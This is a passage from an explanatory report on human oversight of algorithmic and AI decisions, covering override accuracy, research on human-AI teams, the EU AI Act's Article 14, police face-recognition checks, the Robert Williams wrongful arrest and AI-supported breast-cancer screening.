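| System's error rate | How many times likelier she must be to change a wrong output than a right one | Largest share of right outputs she can spoil if she corrects 60% of errors | Most that a perfect overseer could add to accuracy |
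|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 15% | 20 points |
| 10% | 9 | 6.7% | 10 points |
| 5% | 19 | 3.2% | 5 points |
| 1% | 99 | 0.6% | 1 point |

If a system has a 1% error rate, an overseer who spoils 4% of its correct outputs adds more errors than she removes, even if she catches every error. The errors that remain in a very good system are probably also harder to see, so the share she catches (*h*) may fall just when it needs to rise. Telling her to be more suspicious won't necessarily help, because suspicion tends to raise both *h* and the share of correct outputs she spoils (*f*).

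An office can find out whether an overseer improves accuracy without knowing *h* and *f*. If all mistakes are equally bad, she improves accuracy when she corrects more cases than she spoils. The caseworker above made 680 changes, of which only 300 (44%) were right, so she lowered accuracy. A city could re-examine a few hundred overrides each year and count how many were right. This would not reveal the errors that overseers missed, but it would show whether their overrides did more good than harm.

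But mistakes are rarely equally bad. A family wrongly refused housing benefit may lose its home, while a wrongly granted claim costs the city some money, part of which it may recover. If each repaired case in the example matters about 1.3 times as much as each spoiled one, the caseworker does more good than harm despite the lower accuracy. An agency could therefore let her grant a claim that the tool would refuse, but require a colleague's agreement before she refuses one that the tool would grant.

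The calculation also requires each case to have a right answer. Benefit rules usually supply one, at least in principle, but reasonable judges may disagree about the proper sentence for the same crime. Because the calculation treats each case separately, it also leaves out errors prevented by fixing the tool. A caseworker who notices that the tool keeps misjudging self-employed applicants, and gets the provider to fix it, may prevent thousands of errors that never appear in her override record.

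### What happens when people and AI work together

Researchers have run enough experiments to show how often combinations of people and AI succeed. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They compared different tasks using Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

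Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (0.46). When the AI alone outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI (−0.54). In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as in most oversight mandates. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

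One study in the collection illustrates the pattern because it kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same across tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. On classifying images of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people alone scored 81% and the two together 90%. Since the AI was wrong 27% of the time in both tasks, people had to be more than 2.7 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one for the combination to beat the AI alone. They were well above that ratio with the birds, where they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. They were below it with the reviews, where they must have changed at least 5% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to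 trust themselves.

The same three researchers published a successor in *AutoAnalysis* on 26 October 2026 (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find, read and code the studies, and covered only generative AI. Across 1,955 results in 420 papers, combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Arrangements that gave people and AI different parts of a task did better than those that didn't. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each automated stage, and they regard the findings about what makes combinations succeed as hypotheses. The newer analysis also excludes simple predictive models, such as many government risk scores, so the 2024 results are closer to a welfare office's situation.

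Whether these experiments support Green depends on what human oversight is compared with. They favour giving caseworkers the tool over having them decide unaided. But when the tool is better than the caseworkers, they suggest that giving a person the final say will on average make decisions less accurate than letting the tool decide alone. Green's statement that human discretion "does not improve outcomes" fits the second comparison much better than the first. Results also varied enormously between experiments in both analyses, so neither average can predict what will happen in a particular office.

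### The second flaw: cover for the system, blame for the staff

Green's second objection is that mandates make flawed algorithms look safe to use. He suggests that a policymaker might want staff to override an algorithm regularly because it makes too many errors or ignores something essential to the decision. In either case, he argues, the agency should fix the algorithm or stop using it. Human oversight lets the agency reassure the public without doing either.

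Michigan's experience supports him, even though human review there appears to have helped a great deal, because overseers can add the most accuracy to systems that no agency should be running. The state's MIDAS system flagged people for unemployment fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any person being involved. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, according to Crootof and colleagues. Where a person had reviewed the accusation, the figure was 44%. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the two sets of cases. But when a system is wrong 93% of the time, even tossing a coin over each flagged claimant would produce more correct decisions.

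Green's main legal example is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The judge who sentenced Loomis had a risk report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The supreme court allowed judges to keep using such reports. They may treat a score as one factor among many but may not use it to determine how severe a sentence is, according to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016). The court also required the scores to come with a written warning about the tool's limitations, according to ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016).

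Green finds this reasoning circular. The court praised risk scores because they could lead to better sentences, yet it upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, which is what worried the court. There is no reason to buy a score that may only accompany sentences judges would have reached anyway. Green adds that judges cannot reliably limit a score's influence on them, because people often do not notice it.

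The court has a partial answer, because its ruling lets a judge give the score some weight without letting it settle the sentence, as she does with a defendant's age or remorse. The reasoning is circular only where the court defends the score by pointing out that it made no difference. Even so, over thousands of cases a factor with any weight will change some sentences, and the ruling gives judges no way to tell which ones. Abrahamson, a member of the court, agreed with the result in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* but wrote that the sentencing judge must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record, which would at least give an appeal court something to examine. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, published by the tool's vendor, equivant, announced the decision under the heading "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing". The vendor presented a ruling full of cautions as an endorsement, which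 is close to what Green means by legitimising.

Mandates also affect who takes the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

Her first case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. Staff had left backup pipes closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed it. The operators also had no direct reading of how much cooling water was in the reactor. They had to infer the amount from another tank, which looked full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Over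 a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators had made things much worse. But other people had designed the control room, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged filter that started the accident.

Elish chose famous accidents to show how blame moves, so her cases are not evidence of how often it does. Still, other examples are easy to find. Ten sailors died in 2017 when the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another ship after its crew, using confusing touchscreen controls, transferred the steering without realising it. Crootof and colleagues recount that the Navy charged the captain with homicide and went on to install a modified version of the system across its destroyers. Green argues that government agency leaders and vendors can credit the algorithm when it works and blame the operator when it fails. Austria's employment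 service, for instance, praised its job-seeker algorithm as objective while calling it only a "second opinion".

The AI Act guards against part of this by not placing its oversight duties on the caseworker, but her employer can still discipline her and a newspaper can still name her. Some legal scholars want to go further. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that many failures of human-in-the-loop arrangements are outside the human's control, and that the law should assign responsibility accordingly instead of making the person a scapegoat. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability from the people in the loop to those outside it, whose choices shape the product.

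### Institutional oversight

Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must pass two stages before it may use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. He does not conclude that governments should let algorithms run alone or never use them.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report to justify the algorithm. Some uses are off the table however accurate they are; Green would put police face recognition in this category. For the rest, the agency considers how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. Trustworthiness requires rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, and access to the code, the training data and the development process. The two answers lead to a default:

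| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people; the algorithm helps where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people; the algorithm helps where rigorous research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must then show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests quick experiments with laypeople to find obvious problems, followed by laboratory tests with the staff who would use the tool. The agency must also plan how to monitor how staff use the tool afterwards, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

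In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and may not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body approves. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology after a public meeting. State and federal agencies could use the procedure American regulators already follow to publish draft rules, take comments and respond to them.

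To do this for the housing-benefit tool, the city would need people who can design experiments, caseworkers with time to take part, and a few hundred past claims with reliable answers. It would have to repeat at least some of the work when the provider updated the model. A large city could manage, and perhaps share its results, but a small town might give up on the tool. Until the evidence exists, Green would keep human decision-making by default, which is cautious only if the human decisions are good. Where caseworkers are slow, inconsistent or prejudiced, delaying the tool harms applicants.

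Some of his own objections also apply to the proposal. He criticises mandates for leaving "meaningful" undefined, but he doesn't say how trustworthy an algorithm must be, or how large an improvement the experiments must show. He demands evidence that human oversight works, yet has no trial showing that institutional oversight does. If a person in the loop can make a bad algorithm look respectable, a city council vote could do so more effectively. The council meeting may attract vendors and campaigners but nobody who claims housing benefit. The experiments are the more valuable half of the plan because, regardless of who attends the meeting, they could expose a bad arrangement before it harms anyone.

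The gap between his plan and European practice has narrowed a little since 2022, when he could find no policy that required anyone to test how people and an algorithm perform together before use. The draft European standard now has a clause on testing for automation bias, and Spain's guide recommends planting errors before launch. Neither requires public approval before a system is used.

### Reasons for a human other than accuracy

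So far the question has been whether overseers correct errors. Crootof and colleagues count nine jobs that a human in the loop may do, and correction is only one. A person may also:

- take over when the system breaks down;
- give reasons for a decision;
- respect the dignity of the people it affects;
- carry responsibility for it;
- stand as a token that somebody has done something;
- slow the process down;
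- keep a job that automation would otherwise remove;
- help users deal with the machine.

Some of these jobs are admirable and some are not, and regulators rarely state which they have in mind. The choice matters because each job needs different powers. A person who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains decisions must understand how the system reached them but does not necessarily need the power to change them, while someone who absorbs blame only needs to be present.

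This is a good reply to anyone who judges oversight by accuracy alone. It is a weaker defence of existing mandates, because the more admirable purposes of oversight also depend on demanding conditions.

Dignity is the most common reason given in Europe for requiring human oversight. In its strong form, the argument is that a machine reduces a person to an object by deciding something important about her, and that a human decision is inherently more respectful. A related argument, based on equality, is that whoever judges others should be liable to the same kind of judgement, which a machine never is. Both arguments would still apply if machines became more accurate than people. They are strong when a court sends someone to prison, but weaker for a telephone network or a forecast of sewer repairs. They also fail if the human is a clerk who approves forty files an hour, because an applicant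 whose file nobody read has not been treated with the respect that a human decision is supposed to provide. Protecting dignity therefore requires much the same time and attention as correcting errors, and a mandate that provides neither time nor attention fails to do either.

Contestability, the ability to challenge a decision, has a firmer practical basis. Someone who loses a benefit needs reasons she can argue against and a person with the authority to hear her. An algorithm may be unable to give her usable reasons. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But human involvement could also make a bad decision more acceptable without making it any better, and an official who took no part in the reasoning can only invent an explanation afterwards. Still, contestability does not require a person to approve every case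 in advance. The city could let the tool handle simple claims and use the time saved for proper appeals. To address Green's warning about after-the-fact review, it would have to tell people they can appeal, decide appeals quickly, and continue payments in the meantime if stopping them would do serious harm.

Accountability is the most dangerous of the three to invoke. A person can fairly answer for a decision if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make it. If she lacks any of these, she becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system she had little control over. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility lead to much the same test. A mandate that relies on accountability should therefore name the manager who set the caseload as well as the caseworker who signed the decision.

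One of the more modest jobs, slowing the system down, withstands Green's criticism better than these. A person who has to act on every case does this even if she rarely disagrees with the system. MIDAS could issue accusations as fast as its computers ran. Requiring an official to open each file would have limited the number of accusations per week and given complaints time to arrive. Delay is a crude protection, and it holds up good decisions too, but it doesn't depend on anyone's skill at spotting errors.

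### Article 14 as one duty among several

Defenders of the AI Act can also reply that Green criticises an exemption that the Act does not grant. In his account, a mandate lets an agency use a doubtful algorithm because a person oversees it. That describes Article 22 of the GDPR fairly well. Under the AI Act, however, oversight is in addition to the other requirements for high-risk systems, so adding an overseer does not exempt a system from any of them.

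The reply answers the charge of a legal loophole, but it does not show that the duties will work together as intended. A provider that finds an awkward weakness late in development can spend months retraining the model or, far more cheaply, add a line to the instructions telling overseers to watch for it. Unless the final standard limits how much risk a provider may leave to the overseer, providers could still rely on oversight to handle problems they have not solved. The Act's accuracy requirements do not settle the question that the override formula raises either, because a provider can report how accurate its tool is alone without measuring the decisions that caseworkers make with it.

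Crootof and colleagues made a related criticism of the 2021 draft. The draft split duties between the company that builds a system and the organisation that uses it, so nobody was responsible for the person and the machine as a whole. The organisation only had to follow the instructions; the draft did not require it to train overseers, give them authority or protect them from fatigue. Article 26 of the final Act fixed much of this, but responsibility remains split.

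They contrast the draft with American railway rules, which require designers of automatic train control to allow for people's imperfect memory and limited ability to process information. Designers must also keep the operator actively involved so that she does not lose track of what the train is doing. The rules would not transfer directly to a benefits office, which lacks the railways' specialist regulator and plain measure of failure. But for the housing tool, a regulator could similarly ask how many files a person can check in an hour before she stops noticing mistakes.

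Duties to test, train or monitor cannot resolve one of Green's objections. He argues that if a use of AI is unjust even when accurate, as he believes police face recognition is, better oversight only makes it harder to oppose. The Act deals with such uses through its list of bans. Sixty-two civil society organisations asked for a longer list while the Commission was drafting the law. The 2021 proposal instead classed most of the uses they named as high-risk, allowing them under conditions that included human oversight.

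## Face-recognition matches and the two-person check

Article 14 gives a concrete instruction for only one category of system, which includes the police face recognition that Green would rule out. At least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An inspector can check whether that happened, unlike the general requirement that people oversee systems "effectively".

The relevant legal category is remote biometric identification. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* quotes the definition: a system that identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. This covers a police van with cameras that scan a shopping street for wanted people, but not an airport gate that only compares a traveller with her own passport photo, because the Act excludes such one-to-one verification (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

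### From a passing face to an alert

The software turns each face into a template, a set of numbers that describes its features. It compares this template with that of every person on a watch list and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score exceeds a threshold that someone chose in advance, the system sends an alert with the two pictures. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes a system with scores from 0 to 1 and a threshold of 0.55. A lower threshold finds more of the people on the watch list but also flags more people who are not on it.

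Even a tiny error rate produces many false alerts when the system makes enough comparisons. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera linked to a watch list of 10,000. That makes a billion comparisons, so a system that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million will raise about 1,000 false alerts. To reduce that to ten, the police need a threshold at which the system wrongly matches only one pair in 100 million.

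The choice of threshold can therefore prevent far more false alerts than a reviewer could catch, yet Article 14 does not mention it. In a lawsuit over biometric video surveillance in Frankfurt, the German campaign group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte objects, among other things, to the lack of binding rules for setting the minimum similarity threshold (*Klagebegruendung an das Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt am Main*, 2026).

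### The rule and its exemption

Under paragraph 5, the deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The Act's preamble, which the data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, makes this easier to satisfy by allowing both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. It also says that the check should not cause unnecessary delay, and that it may be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically, though such a log can't show whether the second person looked at the pictures.

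The paragraph then exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person check wherever EU or national law considers the check disproportionate. Those four fields cover police scanning faces from a van, a detective trying to identify someone in a still from a shop's camera, and an official trying to identify an asylum seeker.

Other parts of the Act already restrict the police. It generally bans live identification in public places for law enforcement, with some exceptions, as Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains. Police may still search recorded footage if they follow extra procedural rules and their country has updated its law, according to EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*. If every member state made full use of the exemption from the two-person check, the police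 would not have to follow it, but a football stadium scanning for banned fans still would, where data protection law allows such scanning.

However, the exemption needs a basis in law, so a police chief cannot claim it just because a second reviewer is inconvenient. In 2024, Germany's government proposed letting the asylum office match faces. According to an opinion on the Bundestag's website, the reasoning attached to the bill said that this power would comply with Article 14. That does not settle whether two people would have to check each match, because the exemption is itself part of Article 14.

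The case for an exemption is strongest for live alerts, because a wanted person can disappear into a crowd while two officers compare pictures. A detective searching old footage has hours or days, so exempting those searches too would be hard to justify on grounds of delay.

### What officers did with alerts in London

The AI Act does not apply in London, but police trials of face recognition there show what can happen to a human check in practice. Fussey and Murray studied the last six of ten trial deployments, between June 2018 and February 2019. Officers in a control room, often a van, judged each alert. If they found it credible, they radioed a description to colleagues nearby, who stopped the person and checked their identity.

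Of the 42 alerts that Fussey and Murray analysed, officers rejected 16 and tried to stop someone after the other 26. Four people disappeared into the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that the system had been right about eight and wrong about 14.

These figures suggest that the check failed to stop at least 47% of false matches. Nobody verified the 16 alerts that the officers rejected, but even if all 16 were false, the officers still acted on 14 of 30 false matches.

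Commanders told officers at every briefing that an alert alone did not prove anyone's identity, but at one briefing an officer also called the system "100% effective" at spotting people on the list. No one in the control room rejected an alert until midway through the third of the six deployments. At the first two, the street team stood so close to the cameras that the control room had only seconds to decide. One of those two deployments produced a single alert in ten hours, which officers judged credible but which turned out to be wrong.

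Fussey and Murray call the overall tendency a "presumption to intervene". It was clearest on the last day, when street officers carried handheld devices that received alerts at the same moment as the van. The devices also showed candidates below the 0.55 threshold. Street officers never rejected a decision by the officers in the van to stop someone, but they frequently overruled decisions not to. When the officers in the van disagreed, the policy was to stop the person. Street officers made the decisive choice in at least five stops, and two led to the arrest of a wanted person. In one of the other three, five plainclothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists into a side street.

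London's police now report far fewer false alerts. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that they made 962 arrests after live deployments between September 2024 and September 2025, while the system falsely flagged ten people, eight of them black. The headline is accurate, but six of the ten were still stopped. Even if reviewers prevented the other four stops, they caught 40% of the false alerts, though ten cases are too few to show a reliable rate.

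Police forces often report false alerts as a share of faces scanned. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in a year, or about four per million. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) points out that the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces and got one false alert, or about three per million, but no correct ones. Either rate may reassure a passer-by, but a reviewer needs to know what share of alerts are correct, which depends on how many wanted people walk past.

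Fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, contributed to 173 arrests in 24 operations between October 2025 and March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. A reviewer there has good reason to trust the next alert, which leaves them poorly prepared for the rare false one.

### How well people compare faces

People are much worse at matching two photographs of a stranger than at recognising their friends, though most assume they can do both. Matching faces for a living seems to help little. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked Australian passport officers to compare photos with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photos that showed somebody else. In a second test, they did no better than students.

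A later experiment came closer to what a police reviewer does with a database search. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) showed people a passport photo and the eight most similar faces that commercial software had found among more than a million faces. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the same person or say that the person was absent, and half the lists contained no match.

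| Group | Number tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 48% |
| Passport officers who check such lists in their daily work | 24 | 48% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69% |

Years of service made no difference within either professional group, while individual passport staff ranged from 20% to 85% correct. The examiners missed as many true matches as everyone else but picked the wrong face less often, which matters more for preventing wrongful stops. The experiment included only seven examiners, so it cannot show whether training made them better or the job attracted people who were already better. Either way, "competence" in paragraph 5 should mean a good test score, not years in the post.

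Better software makes the reviewer's job harder. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained reviewers pairs of faces that four commercial algorithms had scored as similar. The reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches at the loosest settings and 21% at the strictest, because the only strangers who pass a strict threshold look very much alike. They also recognised only 67% of the true matches. For the hardest false matches, their error rate varied nearly twofold depending on which algorithm had chosen the pairs, although the algorithms were about equally accurate. A police force could therefore choose software partly by how well its staff catch the software's mistakes.

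A strict threshold still helps. In a million comparisons between different people, a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers at the 8.5% rate would accept 85 of them. A rate of 1 in 100,000 produces ten, and reviewers would accept about one.

Edakoth and colleagues did not tell the reviewers the algorithm's result, and they used high-quality photos with no time limit. A real reviewer knows that the system has found a match, because otherwise she would not see the pair. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which people leaned towards the software's result whether it was right or wrong. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024), the average person using the software did worse than the software alone, though a skilled minority using it did better.

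### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose one reviewer confirms 30% of false matches. If a second, equally good reviewer judges independently and both must agree, they will confirm 30% of 30%, or 9%. If the second always copies the first, the figure stays at 30%, even though the police pay a second salary and the log shows two confirmations. The table adds the true matches, assuming each reviewer confirms 80% of them.

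| Arrangement | False matches confirmed | True matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 80% |
| Both must confirm, judging independently | 9% | 64% |
| Both must confirm, but the second copies the first half the time | 19.5% | 72% |
| Both must confirm, but the second always copies the first | 30% | 80% |
| Either can confirm, judging independently | 51% | 96% |

The last row resembles the final day in London, when either the van or the street team could start a stop. Adding a reviewer who can start a stop alone makes wrongful stops more likely. The second row shows that under the European rule, an independent pair also misses more of the people the police are looking for. If each reviewer confirms 67% of true matches, the figure Edakoth and colleagues measured, a pair would confirm only 45%. Legislators who call the check disproportionate may be thinking of this loss as much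 as the delay.

The second person to check a match could realistically copy the first. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) describes research in which people were more likely to declare a match if a partner had already done so, even when the partner was wrong. This tendency was the same whether they believed the partner was a computer or a person.

The draft European standard has a clause for these systems, and two of its headings in DIN's contents list address the problem. One, "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", could mean that the software must withhold a match until two people have recorded their verdicts. That would rule out handheld devices like London's, which showed raw alerts to officers on the street. The other is "manual reviewer independence mechanisms", and the obvious mechanism is to hide the first verdict from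 the second reviewer, and perhaps the similarity score from both. Planted errors like those in Spain's guide would expose a reviewer who confirms everything. The two reviewers could still discuss a case after recording their verdicts, and White and colleagues note that people match faces more accurately in groups.

Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second cannot make their errors fully independent, because some strangers look alike to everybody. Say half of the false matches are easy to reject, and each reviewer confirms only 10% of them, while the other half are near-doubles, and each reviewer confirms 50%. Each reviewer still confirms 30% of false matches on average. But both reviewers will confirm 1% of the easy ones and 25% of the near-doubles, which makes 13% overall instead of the 9% expected if their errors were independent. Searches of very large databases turn up more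 near-doubles, so a second reviewer helps least there.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on suspicion of stealing watches, which he had not done. They arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit* describes this as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to follow from a false face-recognition match.

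Several people could have stopped Williams's arrest. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search of 49 million photographs returned 243 candidates, from which an examiner at the Michigan State Police chose Williams, whom the software had ranked ninth. A witness then picked him out of a photo line-up, a detective applied for a warrant and a magistrate issued it. The line-up was weaker confirmation of the examiner's choice than it seemed, because the software had selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video.

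Argueta and colleagues had 104 students learn a man's face and then look for him among six photos. In some line-ups they replaced him with the closest look-alike from a database. Students picked the look-alike 8% of the time when the database held 500 images and 20% of the time when it held about 24,000. The search that led to Williams covered about 2,000 times as many images as the larger database.

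Williams sued the detective, the police chief and the city. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the lawsuit alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by omitting facts from the warrant application. It also alleged that the city had no policy on face recognition and had not trained its officers in the dangers of misusing it. A lawyer for the ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented Williams, also blamed "shoddy technology". According to WXYZ's *Detroit Police Department and ACLU reach agreement*, the police department replied that general policies had guided its officers at the time and that it had since written a specific one. Green's warning that blame falls on the operator only partly fits this case. The detective decided what went into the application, but only the city could have provided the training and the policy.

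Detroit settled with Williams on 28 June 2024. The city paid him $300,000 and agreed to audit every case from 2017 to 2023 in which its police had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant, according to WFIN's *Man gets $300K settlement after wrongful accusation; cops change facial recognition technology*. If the audit finds an arrest without independent evidence, the police must tell a prosecutor. Officers may no longer arrest someone on a match alone, or on a line-up that came from a face-recognition search, as IBTimes UK's *Facial Recognition Fail* explains. Argueta and colleagues report that Indiana law goes further and bars police from even holding a line-up for a suspect found by face recognition unless other evidence supports the suspicion.

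These American rules deal with look-alikes better than Article 14 does. Paragraph 5 requires a second person to review the same two pictures, and a close enough look-alike can fool both reviewers. A look-alike is much less likely to share the real thief's fingerprints or to have been in the shop that day. Police can rarely gather such evidence before a live stop, so the two-person check may be the best protection available in that situation. A detective working from recorded footage usually has time to get a second review and gather the other evidence.

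## Breast-cancer screening

Breast screening used a two-person check long before AI. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, though several countries struggle to find enough staff.

In Germany, the two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either suspects cancer, both discuss the mammogram with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. One radiologist's suspicion is therefore enough to trigger a review, whereas a face match needs confirmation from both reviewers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women who went through this process, some with AI and some without. Of every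 1,000 women, about 118 had their mammograms discussed at a conference, 42 came back for tests, ten had a biopsy and six had cancer.

Because biopsies and later diagnoses show who was right, researchers can measure how well radiologists and software work together.

### Three places for the software

The software can replace the second radiologist. If the software or the remaining radiologist flags a mammogram, people decide at the conference. Eisemann and colleagues report that in an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, this arrangement found 4% more cancers and recalled 4% fewer women than two radiologists did. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a more cautious version from the same study, in which both radiologists stay and the software can send a mammogram to the conference even if neither flagged it.

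In triage, the software scores each mammogram, and the score determines how many people look at it. In the Swedish MASAI trial, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system therefore sets the level of supervision over its own work. If it misses a cancer, it will probably give the mammogram a low score, so only one person will check it.

With a safety net, the software checks the radiologist. She reads the mammogram first. If she calls it normal but the software rates it highly suspicious, an alert marks the suspicious area and prompts her to reconsider. This check resembles the independent benchmark that Baum and Laux propose for people who both decide and oversee. She also has to commit to a judgement before she sees the software's, the technique Green's review found promising.

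The five abilities in Article 14(4) mean something different in each arrangement:

| Ability | Software as second reader | Software as triage | Software as safety net |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor | Know which cancers it tends to miss | Track cancers that turn up later in women with low scores | Know that no alert means only "not highly suspicious" |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Give its flag no more weight than the evidence supports | Do not treat a low score as a colleague's second opinion | Do not rush the first look because an alert may follow |
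| (c) Interpret the output | Know how often a flag turns out to be cancer | Know what each score means in this version | Know how often an alert turns out to be cancer |
| (d) Disregard or override | Dismiss the flag at the conference | Ask for a second reader despite a low score | Reject the alert |
| (e) Stop | Bring back the second radiologist | Return to double reading for everyone | Switch off the alerts and carry on |

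In the first two arrangements, the stop button is usable only if the programme has staff in reserve. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44% in the MASAI trial, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. A programme that had reduced its staff to match would need almost 80% more readings as soon as it switched the software off.

A score from 1 to 10 is also hard to interpret because its meaning can change between software versions. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Suppose that a tenth of all women score 10 with either version and that screening finds six cancers per 1,000 women. With the older version, about five of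 every 100 women who score 10 would have one of these cancers, compared with about one in 1,200 of those who score 9 or less. With the newer version, the figure for the lower scores falls to about one in 2,300, so the same low score would mean about half the risk after a software update. For radiologists to interpret the output correctly, a provider would have to publish such figures for every version. The German software's AI models changed three times in the 20 months that Eisemann and colleagues studied.

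### What happened to 106,000 Swedish women

MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the software sorted the mammograms and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women, AI-supported screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.1 for double reading. The difference was not quite statistically significant. The expert panel's paper gives later figures of 6.4 and 5.0.

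Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never harm the woman, so finding more cancers is not always a benefit. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial aimed to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI narrowly stayed within the limit of 1.20.

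The trial did not establish that AI reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis in the years after screening. Its data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The medical news site ecancer nevertheless reported that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in those years.

Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the additional cancers found at screening, which would have raised it to about 78% even if interval cancers had stayed at the control group's rate. If some of the additional cancers were harmless, the improvement is smaller than it appears. The expert panel thinks most of the gain is real, because the additional cancers were mainly small,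 invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes.

Both software versions gave the top score of 10 to about 45% of interval cancers in the comparison study, but that score only adds a second reader. The radiologists still have to see something worth a recall, and they must clear the great majority of women with that score. This helps explain why interval cancers did not fall further.

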